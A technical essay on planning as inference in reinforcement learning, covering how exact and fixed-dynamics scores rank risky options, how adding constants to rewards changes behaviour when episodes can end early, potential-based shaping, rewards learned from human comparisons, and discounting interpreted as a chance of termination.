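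A designer can choose the rewards so that the exact score ranks every lottery correctly. If u is the true utility of a whole trajectory, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then setting the return to ln u makes the success probability equal to u, so the exact score ranks lotteries by expected utility. Dividing this return into a reward for each step requires the utility to be a product of one factor per step, such as the chance of surviving each day of a journey. Total earnings do not have this form, because they are a sum over days. If the return itself measures what the designer wants, the exact score reliably ranks only sure outcomes.

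### What the entropy term adds

The fixed-dynamics score is the expected return plus the entropy of the policy. It takes an ordinary average over the environment's randomness, so it ranks options with equal entropy by expected return. Entropy can still change which policy scores highest.

In the example, always taking the sure option scores −1. Tossing a coin between the two options has an average reward of −1.25, and adding its entropy of 0.693 gives a score of −0.557. The best policy takes the sure option 62% of the time and scores −0.526. If we multiply the rewards by 10, the coin toss scores −11.8 against −10 for the sure option, and the best policy takes the sure option 99.3% of the time. If we multiply them by 0.1, it takes the sure option only 51% of the time. The sure option is more probable at every scale.

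The entropy of later choices can reverse the order. Suppose the agent must press one of five identical buttons after the gamble, while the sure option ends at once. The buttons do nothing, but choosing among them at random has an entropy of ln 5, or about 1.61. The gamble is now worth −1.5 + 1.61 = 0.11, more than the sure option's −1. Levine drops the uniform prior over actions as a constant, but it is constant only if every state has the same number of actions. If we keep the prior, the entropy term becomes minus the divergence between the policy and a uniform choice. Pressing a button at random then adds nothing, and the gamble is worth −1.5 again.

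*Path Integral Control and Bounded Rationality*, by Braun, Ortega and colleagues, argues that the divergence term represents a real use of resources. A decision-maker starts with a default way of choosing, and moving away from it takes information processing, which uses physical resources. The paper measures this resource use as the divergence times a constant α and subtracts it from expected utility. At α near 0, the decision-maker maximises expected utility, and at a very large α it keeps its default. The derivation assumes that the decision-maker can choose any probability distribution over the outcomes, which fits a choice between actions but not a coin toss.

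The randomness is a side effect for designers who have no such cost in mind. In *VIREL*, Fellows and Mahajan (2018) list difficulty in learning deterministic policies among the problems with maximum entropy methods.

Rawlik and colleagues offer two ways to remove it. If we allow only deterministic policies and start from a uniform prior, minimising the divergence with the dynamics fixed is equivalent to minimising expected cost. We can also allow random policies and repeat the inference, using each round's policy as the prior for the next. In the example, this raises the share of the sure option from 62% after one round to 99.3% after ten. Rawlik and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to the lowest expected cost.

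Repeating exact conditioning also removes the randomness, but it leads to a different policy. The gamble's share is 59% after one round and 97% after ten. Rawlik and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to the optimum of the exponential utility. They suggest making the scale very small, which makes the optimum nearly risk-neutral. The sure option then wins, but slowly. With the rewards multiplied by 0.1, its share is only 51% after one round and reaches 98% after about a hundred.

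The table lists the effects of changing the total return. The entries for the linear encoding apply when the designer recomputes the bounds after each change.

| Change to every total return | Linear encoding | Exact-inference score | Fixed-dynamics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | Ranking unchanged | Ranking unchanged | Ranking unchanged |
| Multiply by a positive number | Ranking unchanged | Sure outcomes keep their order, but risky options may swap | Order by average return unchanged, but the weight of entropy changes |
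| Apply any strictly increasing transformation | Sure outcomes keep their order, but risky options may swap | Sure outcomes keep their order, but risky options may swap | Sure outcomes keep their order apart from entropy, but risky options may swap |

For the last row, suppose we change the −1 in the example to −2 and leave 0 and −3 alone. The three outcomes stay in the same order, but the gamble now wins under the linear encoding because its average is −1.5, which is better than −2. If we change the −1 to −0.5 instead, the sure option wins under the exact score, −0.5 against −0.645. The first row applies to a constant added once per trajectory, not at every step.

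### Is exact conditioning a mistake?

Exact conditioning uses only Bayes' rule. An observer who learns that the robot did well should conclude that it probably did not topple on the ramp. The calculation in the example is also correct that the gamble produces the success event more often, 52% of the time against 37%, but that event does not match the designer's goal. On this view, a designer who dislikes the answer should change the encoding rather than the inference.

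Fixing the dynamics gives sensible behaviour, but Levine finds this restriction somewhat unsatisfying because it departs from plain inference in a probabilistic model. He recovers a connection by showing that the restricted problem is a form of variational inference, which gives a lower bound on the log-probability of success. In the example, with both options equally likely beforehand, the true log-probability of success is −0.81, and the best bound with fixed dynamics is −1.22. In variational inference, one would ordinarily try to close this gap by allowing a wider family of distributions, but here that would let the planner change the coin's odds again. The approximation gives better decisions because it rules out such changes, which supports using it for control but makes it odd to call the result an approximate answer to the inference problem.

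In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) argue that planning is a distinct type of inference. They show that the usual types all maximise the same average score plus an entropy term, and differ only in which entropies that term includes. Marginal inference, which sums over everything uncertain, includes the entropy of both the policy and the environment, while planning, in their account, includes only the environment's. Applying this and the two earlier scores to the example gives four combinations.

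| | Odds free to change, at a price | Dynamics fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy counted | −0.11, gamble taken 59% of the time | −0.53, sure option taken 62% of the time |
| Policy entropy not counted | −0.645, gamble always taken | −1, sure option always taken |

Marginal inference is at the top left, Levine's fixed-dynamics score at the top right, and ordinary expected reward at the bottom right. The planning inference of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues is at the bottom left when λ is 1. They define its target as the best exponential utility and present λ as a way to choose between risk-neutral and risk-seeking policies. Their method maximises expected reward only as λ approaches 0. Nuijten and colleagues say the correction for policy entropy penalises plans that rely on lucky states. In the example, the gamble still ranks first with that correction alone. Minimising cross-entropy maximises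 expected reward only if the planner's beliefs about transitions also equal the true dynamics.

The experiments in the 2024 paper mostly measure the ability to react to events, not attitude to risk. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues generated 5,000 small random problems with an all-or-nothing reward at the last step. Their approximate planning method beat all the other types of inference when the dynamics were very unpredictable, but two older types did better when the dynamics were nearly deterministic. Because the return in these problems can take only two values, every increasing utility ranks policies by the probability of the higher one, so risk-seeking and risk-neutral planners agree. The new method's advantage came from reacting to events. One of the older types, marginal MAP, commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance. In a problem designed to expose this weakness, a planner based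 on marginal MAP gave up reward to avoid situations that would need a reaction, and earned 0.33 against 1 for the new method. On the six competition domains that Wu and Khardon had used, the new method, run with λ close to 0, was competitive throughout and had a clear advantage in the two least predictable.

A different objection concerns uncertainty that comes from the agent's own ignorance. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, consider an agent that must learn which of N actions is best. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, and actions 3 to N give slightly less. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent does not know which. Trying it once would tell the agent, so it is worth doing if the agent has enough tries left.

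The usual methods put the agent's average estimate of the reward inside the exponential. If both possibilities are equally likely, that estimate is 0 for action 2, so action 2 looks worse than every other action. With 100 actions and rewards multiplied by 5, the agent picks it about 0.007% of the time. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that the resulting "posterior" has no general connection to the agent's real probability that an action is best. This weakens the Bayesian defence of exact conditioning, since applying Bayes' rule is meaningful only to the extent that the event it conditions on is meaningful.

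Their remedy, K-learning, averages the exponential over the agent's beliefs. Action 2 then has a weight of ½(exp(10) + exp(−10)), or about 11,000, against about 148 for each of the other actions. The agent therefore picks it 43% of the time. On this problem, they measured regret, the total reward lost compared with knowing the answer from the start. The best possible strategy had an average regret of 1.5, and K-learning had at most 2.2. The usual method's regret grew in proportion to the number of actions, even at its best setting.

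K-learning thus uses the same risk-seeking average that goes wrong on the coin toss, but applies it to what the agent does not know. Optimism makes sense there because even a bad outcome gives the agent information it can use later. The practical version of K-learning adds a bonus to each action's estimated reward, and the bonus shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. It takes an ordinary average over next states, as the fixed-dynamics backup does. With enough experience, the agent therefore values the gamble between 0 and −3 at −1.5, however optimistic it was at first.

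## Adding a constant when episodes can end early

Levine claims that subtracting the largest reward gives an "exactly equivalent" reward. This is true in his derivation, where the number of steps is fixed, but when a policy can influence how long an episode lasts, the subtraction can change which policy is best.

### Fixed lengths and constant discounting

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step changes every return by cT if all trajectories have T steps. Subtracting the maximum reward is the case c = −r_max. The gap between any two policies therefore stays the same, whether we compare them by expected return, exact-inference score or fixed-dynamics score.

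In a task without a fixed end and with a constant discount factor γ, adding c to each reward changes every return by c + γc + γ²c + …, which is c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, subtracting 1 from each reward lowers every return by 10. Levine describes such a discount as a chance of 1 − γ, whatever the action, of moving to an absorbing state, which has reward 0 and which the agent can never leave. Every policy therefore has the same average number of steps before the end, so the shift changes every policy's expected return by the same amount.

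### When a policy can end the episode

Suppose a patrol robot can walk its round for ten steps, earning 0.5 on each, or switch itself off immediately, which ends the episode with no reward. Patrolling is better, with a total of 5 rather than 0. The largest reward in the task is 1, for reporting a fire, so subtracting 1 from every reward leaves none above zero. Each patrol step then earns −0.5, so patrolling totals −5 and switching off, still at 0, becomes the better choice.

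The same reversal appears in the probabilities. A patrolling robot has to succeed at ten steps in a row, each with probability exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, so its overall probability of success is about 0.7%. A robot that has switched itself off has no steps left to fail at, so its probability of success is 1.

We can fix this by letting the ended episode continue in an absorbing state until the ten steps are over, and subtracting 1 at each of those extra steps too. Switching off then scores −10 and patrolling −5, which restores the gap of 5. The last column of the table assumes that the two options were equally likely beforehand. In the first row, that column uses exp(reward) as a weight because the original rewards do not give valid probabilities.

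| Rewards | Patrol | Switch off | Probability of patrolling, given success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 99.3% |
| Subtract 1 from each patrol step | −5 | 0 | 0.7% |
| Subtract 1 from each patrol step and each step after switching off | −5 | −10 | 99.3% |

Levine's equivalence therefore depends on whether the absorbing state's reward is also reduced by 1. Before the subtraction, that reward is 0, which is 1 below the maximum. If it stays at 0 afterwards, it equals the new maximum, and ending the episode is worth as much as earning the maximum reward at every later step.

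A policy with average return G and average length L scores G + cL after c is added to every reward, so subtracting the maximum reward r_max lowers the score by r_max per step. The ranking of two policies with different average lengths reverses when c crosses −(G₁ − G₂)/(L₁ − L₂). For the patrol robot, this threshold is −5/10, or −0.5. Subtracting 0.4 from every reward gives patrolling a score of 1, which still beats the alternative's 0, while subtracting 0.6 gives it −1, which loses.

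A positive shift has the opposite effect. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give the example of a grid world, a maze of square cells, where an agent earns −1 per step until it reaches a goal. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the agent earns +1 per step and the best policy is to stay away from the goal. Designers who keep all their rewards at or below 0 do not need a shift and avoid the problem.

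### A shift that leaves the ranking alone

We can work out which additions to the reward are safe for average returns. Let γ(s, a) be the probability that the episode continues after action a in state s. An ended episode earns nothing more, so Bellman's equation is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ(s, a) × E[V(s′)]

We look for an extra reward δ(s, a) that raises the value of every state by the same amount c until the episode ends. With this extra reward, the value of an action becomes

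r(s, a) + δ(s, a) + γ(s, a) × (E[V(s′)] + c) = Q(s, a) + δ(s, a) + γ(s, a) × c

This must equal Q(s, a) + c, so

δ(s, a) = c × (1 − γ(s, a))

All action values in a state shift by the same amount, so their order does not change. The fixed-dynamics policy also stays the same because it depends only on the differences between them.

Since 1 − γ(s, a) is the probability that the episode ends at this step, the extra reward is the expected value of receiving c if it ends there. An episode can end only once, so every policy receives c exactly once, provided that every policy eventually ends the episode. If c were −100 and the robot could continue forever, it could avoid the −100 by never stopping.

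A uniform shift has this form only if the chance of ending is the same everywhere. Suppose one robot patrols a corridor, where each step earns 0.5 and the episode continues with probability 0.99. Another patrols a staircase, where each step earns 1 but the episode continues with probability only 0.5. Their episodes last 100 steps and 2 steps on average, so their average returns are 50 and 2. Subtracting 1 from every step changes these returns to −50 and 0, so the staircase now has the higher return. The neutral shift with c = −100 instead subtracts 1 from each corridor step and 50 from each staircase step. This gives returns of −50 and −98, which keeps the original gap of 48.

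### Potential-based shaping

The neutral shift is a special case of potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. Designers often add rewards for progress to help an agent learn, but these can change the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts the example that motivated the 1999 result. An agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received rewards for progress, and it learned to ride in circles and collect them.

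The remedy is to choose a number Φ(s), the potential, for each state and to pay the agent for changes in it:

extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a trajectory of n steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the discounted sum of the extra rewards is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). All policies share the starting state, so only the final state's potential can affect their ranking. Setting that potential to 0 whenever an episode ends removes the effect. If the potential is −c in every other state, the average extra reward is −cγ(s, a) + c, which is the neutral shift.

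*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) explains that if the potential isn't set to 0 when an episode ends, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) stays in the return and depends on the state in which the episode stops. Adding a constant to every reward causes the same problem. With γ = 0.9, subtracting 1 from every reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential of 10 that does not drop to 0 at the end. The leftover term is 10 for an episode that ends at once and 3.49 for one that ends after ten steps, so the shift gives the agent 6.51 more return for ending at once than for ending after ten steps.

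Cipollone and colleagues deliberately keep the final potential. In a task whose only reward is at the goal, a final potential of 0 gives every failed episode the same return, so the agent can't learn from the return how close it came. Because keeping the potential changes the objective, they train two learners on the same experience. One receives the altered rewards and chooses the actions, while the other receives the original rewards and produces the final policy. The altered rewards therefore only affect where the agent explores, and they prove that the final policy converges to the best one for the original task.

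Even a neutral shift can affect learning. Tabular Q-learning stores a value for each state and action and updates one of these values after every step. Bahrpeyma reports a 2003 result by Wiewiora that shaping has the same effect on these updates as starting all the stored values at the potential. A neutral shift therefore acts like a different initial guess, which enough experience corrects. Bahrpeyma also cites a 2025 study by Müller and Kudenko, who found that adding a constant to the potential measurably improved learning with neural networks, although in theory it should make no difference.

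### Getting rewards below zero without changing the task

The neutral shift does not always produce the negative rewards that the exponential encoding requires. The patrol robot's episode is certain to continue after an ordinary patrol step, so 1 − γ(s, a) is 0 and the reward stays at 0.5 after the shift. When continuing is nearly certain, c must be very large to make a positive reward negative.

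A potential that varies between states is more flexible. The shaped reward is at most 0 for every action if

Φ(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ(s, a) × E[Φ(s′)]

In other words, the potential must be an optimistic estimate of the value that stays optimistic when we look one step ahead. One such estimate is r_max times the number of steps left. It gives the robot −0.5 for each patrol step and −10 for switching off at the start, the same as penalizing the absorbing state. This estimate requires a known limit on the number of steps.

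The tightest potential is the value under the best policy, which for the patrol robot is 0.5 times the number of steps left. Each patrol step then earns 0, and switching off at the start earns −5. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this potential turns the reward into the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for all others, so it fits the exponential encoding without any subtraction. But a designer has to solve the original problem to find it.

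These arguments concern average returns, and the exact-inference score needs more care. Suppose every episode has one step and, with probability one half, a second. Plan A earns 1 and then 2, for an average return of 2, and plan B earns 2 and then −1, for an average of 1.5. The plans are equally likely to end early, so subtracting the maximum reward of 2 from every reward lowers both averages by 3 and leaves plan A ahead.

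Before the subtraction, the exact-inference scores are 2.43 for plan A and 1.62 for plan B. Afterwards, plan A earns −1 and then 0, while plan B earns 0 and then −3. Plan B now scores higher, at −0.645 against −1 for plan A, even though neither plan can affect how long the episode lasts. The subtraction gives short episodes more weight in the average of exp(return), and plan B does better in short episodes.

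For this score, we have to subtract 2 for the missing second step only in the episodes that end early, instead of subtracting the average adjustment from every episode. Every trajectory's total reward then falls by exactly 4, so the scores become −1.57 and −2.38, and the gap is still 0.81.

### Constants hidden in the objective

Two common choices add a constant per step without any visible subtraction. One is the choice between an entropy bonus and a penalty for diverging from a uniform policy. For a state with N actions,

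entropy of the policy = ln N − KL(policy ‖ uniform)

This ln N made the gamble followed by five buttons look good. It also matters when every state has the same number of actions but episodes vary in length, because each extra step adds another ln N.

In the grid world with a reward of −1 per step, the agent can move in four directions. A random move has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39, so it earns a net 0.39. If one of the moves leads to the goal, choosing at random among the other three still earns ln 3 − 1, or 0.10. An agent with an entropy bonus can therefore gain on every step by wandering and avoiding the goal. With the divergence penalty instead, the net reward is at most −1 per step, so the agent has a reason to finish. Multiplying the entropy by a temperature below 1 also reduces the bonus. At a temperature of 0.5, a random move earns 0.69 − 1, or −0.31, so wandering lowers the agent's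 total reward.

The other hidden constant comes from the preference distribution, whose probabilities must add up to 1. If an agent likes N outcomes equally, each one has probability 1/N and a log-probability of −ln N. Suppose the patrol robot can be in any of 100 places and has no preference between them. Each step then has a reward of −ln 100, or −4.61 nats, and a ten-step patrol totals −46.1. Dividing the same building into 200 places lowers the total to −53.0, though the robot's task hasn't changed. An ordinary reward function would give every place 0, so the patrol would also total 0.

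The cross-entropy identity of Nuijten and colleagues contains this constant as the term ln Z at each step. It has no effect when every policy takes the same number of steps, but it penalises staying active when a policy can stop early. To remove the penalty, we can add "switched off" as a 101st outcome, liked as much as each of the other 100, and count it on every remaining step. The total for each trajectory is then 10 × ln 101, or 46.2, whether the robot patrols or not. This also makes explicit how much the designer likes the robot being off.

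### Rewards learned from human comparisons

Instead of writing a reward function, designers can fit one to people's judgements. In the standard method, people see pairs of short clips of behaviour, called segments, and choose the better one of each pair. The model assumes that

P(first segment preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(return of second − return of first))

The segments usually have the same number of steps, so adding a constant to every step raises both returns equally and does not change the probability. Knox and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that researchers therefore cannot tell from these data whether the reward is −1 or +1 per step, though in the grid world the best policies for the two are opposites. They suggest that this may partly explain why researchers commonly force every task to have a fixed length.

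The comparisons also can't determine the discount factor if each segment is a single step, as in the fine-tuning of large language models on single responses, because it then has no effect on the fitted model. If people answer without noise, the comparisons may not determine the sizes of the rewards either. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning and of losing 10. People who compare the outcomes rank winning above safety and safety above losing, whether a win is worth 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth −0.5 on average in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the safe action is better in the first case and the gamble is better in the second.

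They propose instead that people judge a segment by its regret, which is how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. In a task of variable length, changing the per-step constant can change which actions are best. When it does, the regrets change too, so the comparisons carry information about the constant.

The researchers tested both models on a delivery task in a grid of 100 cells. A van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the episode. It lost 1 for each step on ordinary road. They taught people the task with the rewards expressed in dollars, then asked them to compare three-step segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

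In the first batch of data, both segments of a pair always had the same number of steps before the end. On this batch, the standard model always produced policies worse than moving at random, while the regret model always produced nearly optimal ones. To help the standard model, the researchers then collected a second batch that included pairs in which only one segment ended or the two ended at different times, with the missing steps filled in as absorbing steps of reward 0. With all the data, both models produced nearly optimal policies, though the regret model needed fewer comparisons. The regret model also predicted people's choices somewhat better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for the standard model and 0.69 for guessing.

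The absorbing steps work because they fix the zero point. Once the reward after the end is set to 0, adding a constant to all the other steps changes the comparison between a segment that ended early and one that did not. Knox and colleagues call this approach a stopgap. The designer chooses the zero instead of inferring it from the data, and people may not share the assumption behind it. Someone who thinks a finished robot is free to do other useful work would value the time after the end at more than 0.

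Subtracting the maximum reward would undo the repair. In the delivery task, subtracting 50 changes the rewards to 0 for the destination, −100 for a sheep and −51 for a step on ordinary road. Suppose a van is three steps from its destination and next to a sheep. Originally, driving to the destination earned 48 and hitting the sheep earned −50. After the subtraction, driving to the destination earns −102 and hitting the sheep earns −100, so the best policy is to hit the sheep.

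In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues show that when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes the standard model, the algorithm learns an approximation of the optimal advantage and treats it as a reward. This does no harm if the advantage is exact, because the best policies stay the same. But a learned approximation has errors, and its maximum is arbitrary unless something fixes the zero point.

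They tested the effect in 90 small grid worlds with simulated comparisons, varying the amount of data, the segment length and the noise, for 1,080 runs in total. Each run compared two ways of using the learned function. One picks the action with the highest learned value in each state, so adding a constant to the function doesn't change its choices. The other treats the function as a reward and plans ahead.

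They predicted the differences from loops, which are paths that return to their starting state. If some loop has a positive total reward, a planner can repeat it forever instead of ending the episode. If all loops have negative totals, the planner will always end the episode. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and they correctly predicted which did better in 73 of them. In the other two runs, both methods were close to optimal.

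Adding absorbing steps to the simulated data moved the highest learned value in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Knox and colleagues conclude that even with these steps, the learned reward often contains an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the episode. Their simulated judges always followed the regret model, so the experiment does not measure how large the bias would be with real people.

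## Discounting as a chance that the episode ends

A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, which a probability model cannot represent directly. Planning as inference usually handles this by treating γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. This reproduces discounting exactly for average returns, but it changes the planner's objective under the exact-inference score.

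Suppose a sensor sends one reading a day, each worth 1, and every night its battery has a 10% chance of dying for good. The sensor always sends its first reading, sends a second with probability 0.9 and a third with probability 0.81. On average it sends 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 readings. If the battery never died but rewards were discounted by γ = 0.9 per day, the return would also be 10.

### A chance of ending at every step

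Levine gets this result by changing the dynamics. We multiply every transition probability by γ and assign the missing 1 − γ to an absorbing state with reward 0. The agent is then still active at step t, counting from 0, with probability γᵗ, and otherwise it earns nothing. The expected total of the undiscounted rewards is therefore

E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + …

which is the expected discounted return of the original problem. The chance of ending has to be the same in every state and for every action. Otherwise the later weights would depend on what the agent had done.

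In Toussaint and Storkey's random-length model, only the last step T gives a reward, and its probability is P(T) = γᵀ(1 − γ). Since their reward is either 0 or 1, its average is a probability, and

P(reward event) = Σ P(T) × E[r at step T] = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵀ × E[r at step T] = (1 − γ) × V

where V is the expected discounted return. For example, suppose the sensor needs three days to reach its site and sends a reading every day after that. It receives the reward event whenever T is at least 3, which has probability 0.9³, or 0.729. Dividing by 0.1 gives 7.29, the discounted return of a reading every day from day 3 onwards.

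Handling every possible length separately would take a lot of computation. Toussaint and Storkey avoid this by labelling the backward messages by the number of steps left instead of the step number. The chance of a reward with two steps left is the same in a run of 5 steps as in a run of 50, so one forward pass and one backward pass are enough for all lengths. The calculation also gives the probability of each length given that the reward arrived, which the classical value function does not provide. For the travelling sensor, lengths below 3 then have probability zero, and the average T rises from 9 to 12. This change does no harm because their planner looks for the policy that maximizes the probability of the reward event, which is proportional to V.

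Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) present both constructions in *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*. They study a controller that has to reach a target before it enters an unsafe region, as an aircraft must reach its destination without a collision. They add a random clock, independent of the controller, that stops at step n with probability (1 − γ)γⁿ. The discounted value is the average reward at the step when the clock stops, divided by 1 − γ. It is also the average undiscounted total through that step.

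In the target problem, the discounted value is the probability of arriving safely before time runs out, so choosing γ sets a deadline. Suppose a slow route takes 5 steps and is safe with probability 0.95, while a fast route takes 2 steps and is safe with probability 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the fast route has the higher value, 0.648 compared with 0.561. With γ = 0.99, the slow route does, 0.903 compared with 0.784. A designer who wanted only the highest chance of a safe arrival would always choose the slow route.

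These equalities hold only for averages. With one reading a day, the discounted return is always 10, but the number of readings before the battery dies varies, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of about 9.5. A planner that exponentiates the return before averaging will therefore treat the two differently.

### Restarting instead of stopping

*The Dually Flat Geometry of Planning as Inference* (Milosevic, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) uses restarts instead of termination. At each step, the process jumps back to a starting state with probability ρ(s, a) and otherwise follows the usual dynamics. Setting ρ = 1 − γ everywhere reproduces ordinary discounting. The restarts happen in the agent's model, where one episode follows another.

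Since the process runs forever, each pair of state and action takes up a long-run share of the time. Milosevic and colleagues call these shares the visitation measure, and show that

average reward per life = average reward per step / average number of restarts per step

To see this with the sensor, suppose a technician replaces it whenever it dies and the first reading from each new sensor is worth 2. One day in ten is a first day, so the average reward per day is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. Dividing by 0.1 replacements per day gives 11, which is also the discounted return 2 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …

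The shares add up to 1, so inference methods can use them as an ordinary probability distribution. Changing ρ also produces other standard objectives. If the state includes a clock and a restart is certain at step H, the objective is the undiscounted return over a fixed number of steps. As ρ approaches 0, the objective becomes the average reward per step. If ρ depends on the state and action, so does the discount.

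Dividing by the number of restarts matters in this last case. The corridor patrol from the previous section is worth 50 per life and the staircase patrol 2, but the staircase has the higher reward per step, 1 against 0.5. Milosevic and colleagues divide by the restarts when they define the return, whereas the free energy they use for inference is a per-step quantity without the division. The return and the free energy have the same best policy when ρ is constant, but the free energy can favour the staircase when ρ varies.

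### Endings with other odds

The chance of ending can vary from step to step. Let d(t) be the probability that the episode is still running at step t. If the ending is independent of the agent's behaviour, the expected total reward is the sum over t of d(t) × E[rₜ], so any such d(t) acts as a discount function.

Linzner and Koeppl (2019), in *A Variational Perturbative Approach to Planning in Graph-based Markov Decision Processes*, treat discounting as termination in continuous time. They plan for networks of interacting agents and note that many applications have no natural time step. They put a probability density p(T) on the time T when the process ends, and the discount at time t is the probability that it has not yet ended. The density p(T) = −ln(γ) × γᵀ gives the usual discount γᵗ.

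Conversely, any curve that starts at 1 and never rises is a survival curve, with a probability d(t) − d(t+1) that step t is the last. If the curve levels off above 0, that level is the probability that the episode never ends. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, allow a discount function to take any values between 0 and 1 after the first step. This includes curves that rise, such as 1, 0.5, 0.8, which are not survival curves because an episode cannot be more likely to last two steps than one.

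Now suppose that the battery has a fixed nightly chance γ of surviving, but nobody knows it, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability that the sensor is still working on day t is the average of γᵗ over all these values:

∫ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t)

The average γ is 0.5, and a battery known to have γ = 0.5 would last to day 9 with probability 0.002. When γ is unknown, the probability is 0.1, because γ might be close to 1.

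This curve is a case of hyperbolic discounting, 1/(1 + kt) with k = 1. Skalse and Abate cite extensive behavioural science research suggesting that it describes humans and other animals better than exponential discounting does. Its drawback is that 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so a steady reward can have an infinite value. Skalse and Abate therefore assume, for most of their results, that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. Toussaint and Storkey's last-step construction fails for the same reason, because it needs P(T) to be proportional to the discount, and probabilities proportional to 1/(1 + T) cannot add up to 1. For the exponential curve, the probability of ending at a step is proportional to the probability of reaching it, so both constructions work.

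Hyperbolic discounting can also make an agent abandon its own plan. In an example by Skalse and Abate, an agent can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). At either of the first two steps, it can instead go home for a reward of 0. With the discount 1/(1 + t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. One step later, it applies the same discount from the new starting point, and exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home. Skalse and Abate cite proofs that only exponential discounting always avoids such reversals.

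If the discount is interpreted as a chance of survival, the reversal disappears, provided that the agent learns from having survived. Surviving one step is evidence that γ is high. By Bayes' rule, each value of γ now has a weight proportional to γ, and the probability of surviving one more step is 2/3 instead of 1/2. Exercising is then worth −16 + 30 × 2/3 = 4, so the agent carries out its plan. The agent in the original example resets its beliefs at every step, which is reasonable if the discount curve describes its preferences but a mistake if the curve describes the chance that its battery lasts.

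### Putting γ into exact inference

Levine leaves γ out of his derivations. He says it "can be inserted trivially in all cases" by modifying the backups wherever an expectation over next states occurs, including both the exact-inference and the fixed-dynamics backup.

This is correct for the fixed-dynamics backup. With probability 1 − γ the next state is the absorbing state, whose value is 0, so

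Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] + (1 − γ) × 0

The last term disappears, which leaves the expectation multiplied by γ. The absorbing state's value is 0 only if we keep the prior over actions and make it sum to 1. Without the prior, an absorbing state with N actions would gain an entropy of ln N on every step, forever.

The exact-inference backup averages exp V instead of V. The absorbing state has a reward of 0 at every step, so its success probability is 1, and that term stays:

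Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln(γE[exp V(s′)] + 1 − γ)

If we only multiplied the expectation by γ, we would get r + ln γ + ln E[exp V]. This gives the end of the episode a success probability of 0 instead of 1. It subtracts −ln γ (about 0.105 nats when γ is 0.9) from the reward at each step and does not discount later rewards.

The table compares these formulas for γ = 0.9, an immediate reward of 0, and a next state whose value is certain if the episode continues.

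| Value of the next state | Fixed dynamics | Exact inference | Exact inference without the 1 − γ term |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.090 | −0.090 | −0.205 |
| −1 | −0.90 | −0.84 | −1.11 |
| −5 | −4.50 | −2.24 | −5.11 |
| −20 | −18.00 | −2.30 | −20.11 |

The fixed-dynamics and exact-inference columns agree when little reward is at stake. As future rewards get worse, exact inference assigns a higher probability to the episode ending before they are received.

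### An early end as good luck

Conditioning on success changes the chance that the episode ends, just as it lowered the robot's chance of toppling on the ramp. Suppose the sensor costs its owner 1 a day, so every step has a reward of −1, and γ is still 0.9. Before we condition on success, the average T is 9, which means nine more days after the first. Given success on every day, the probability of T is proportional to 0.9ᵀ × exp(−T), or 0.331ᵀ, and the average T falls to about 0.5. The inferred chance that the battery lasts each night falls from 90% to 33%.

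The sensor's true average return is −10, but its exact-inference score is −2.90. That score is the average return under the inferred odds, −1.49, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of those odds from the true odds, 1.41.

Milosevic and colleagues compare the same two quantities for one life in their restart model. They prove that the log-probability of success over a life is at least the average length of a life times the per-step free energy. For the sensor, the two values are −2.90 and −10, so the bound holds. They also state that the two quantities are equal at the best policy. The sensor is a counterexample, because its owner has nothing to decide. Its only policy is therefore its best one, and the two values still differ by about 7.

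A second consequence concerns constants. Adding c to every reward gives a run with last step T an extra c(T + 1). Its weight, with R for the original return, becomes

(1 − γ)γᵀ × exp(R + c(T + 1)) = eᶜ(1 − γ) × (γeᶜ)ᵀ × exp(R)

The factor eᶜ(1 − γ) is the same for every run, so adding c to each reward acts like replacing γ with γeᶜ. Subtracting 1 from each reward lowers the effective discount from 0.99 to 0.364 and the average episode length from 100 steps to 1.6. Adding a constant above −ln γ, which is about 0.01 at γ = 0.99, raises the effective discount above 1, and the total weight can become infinite.

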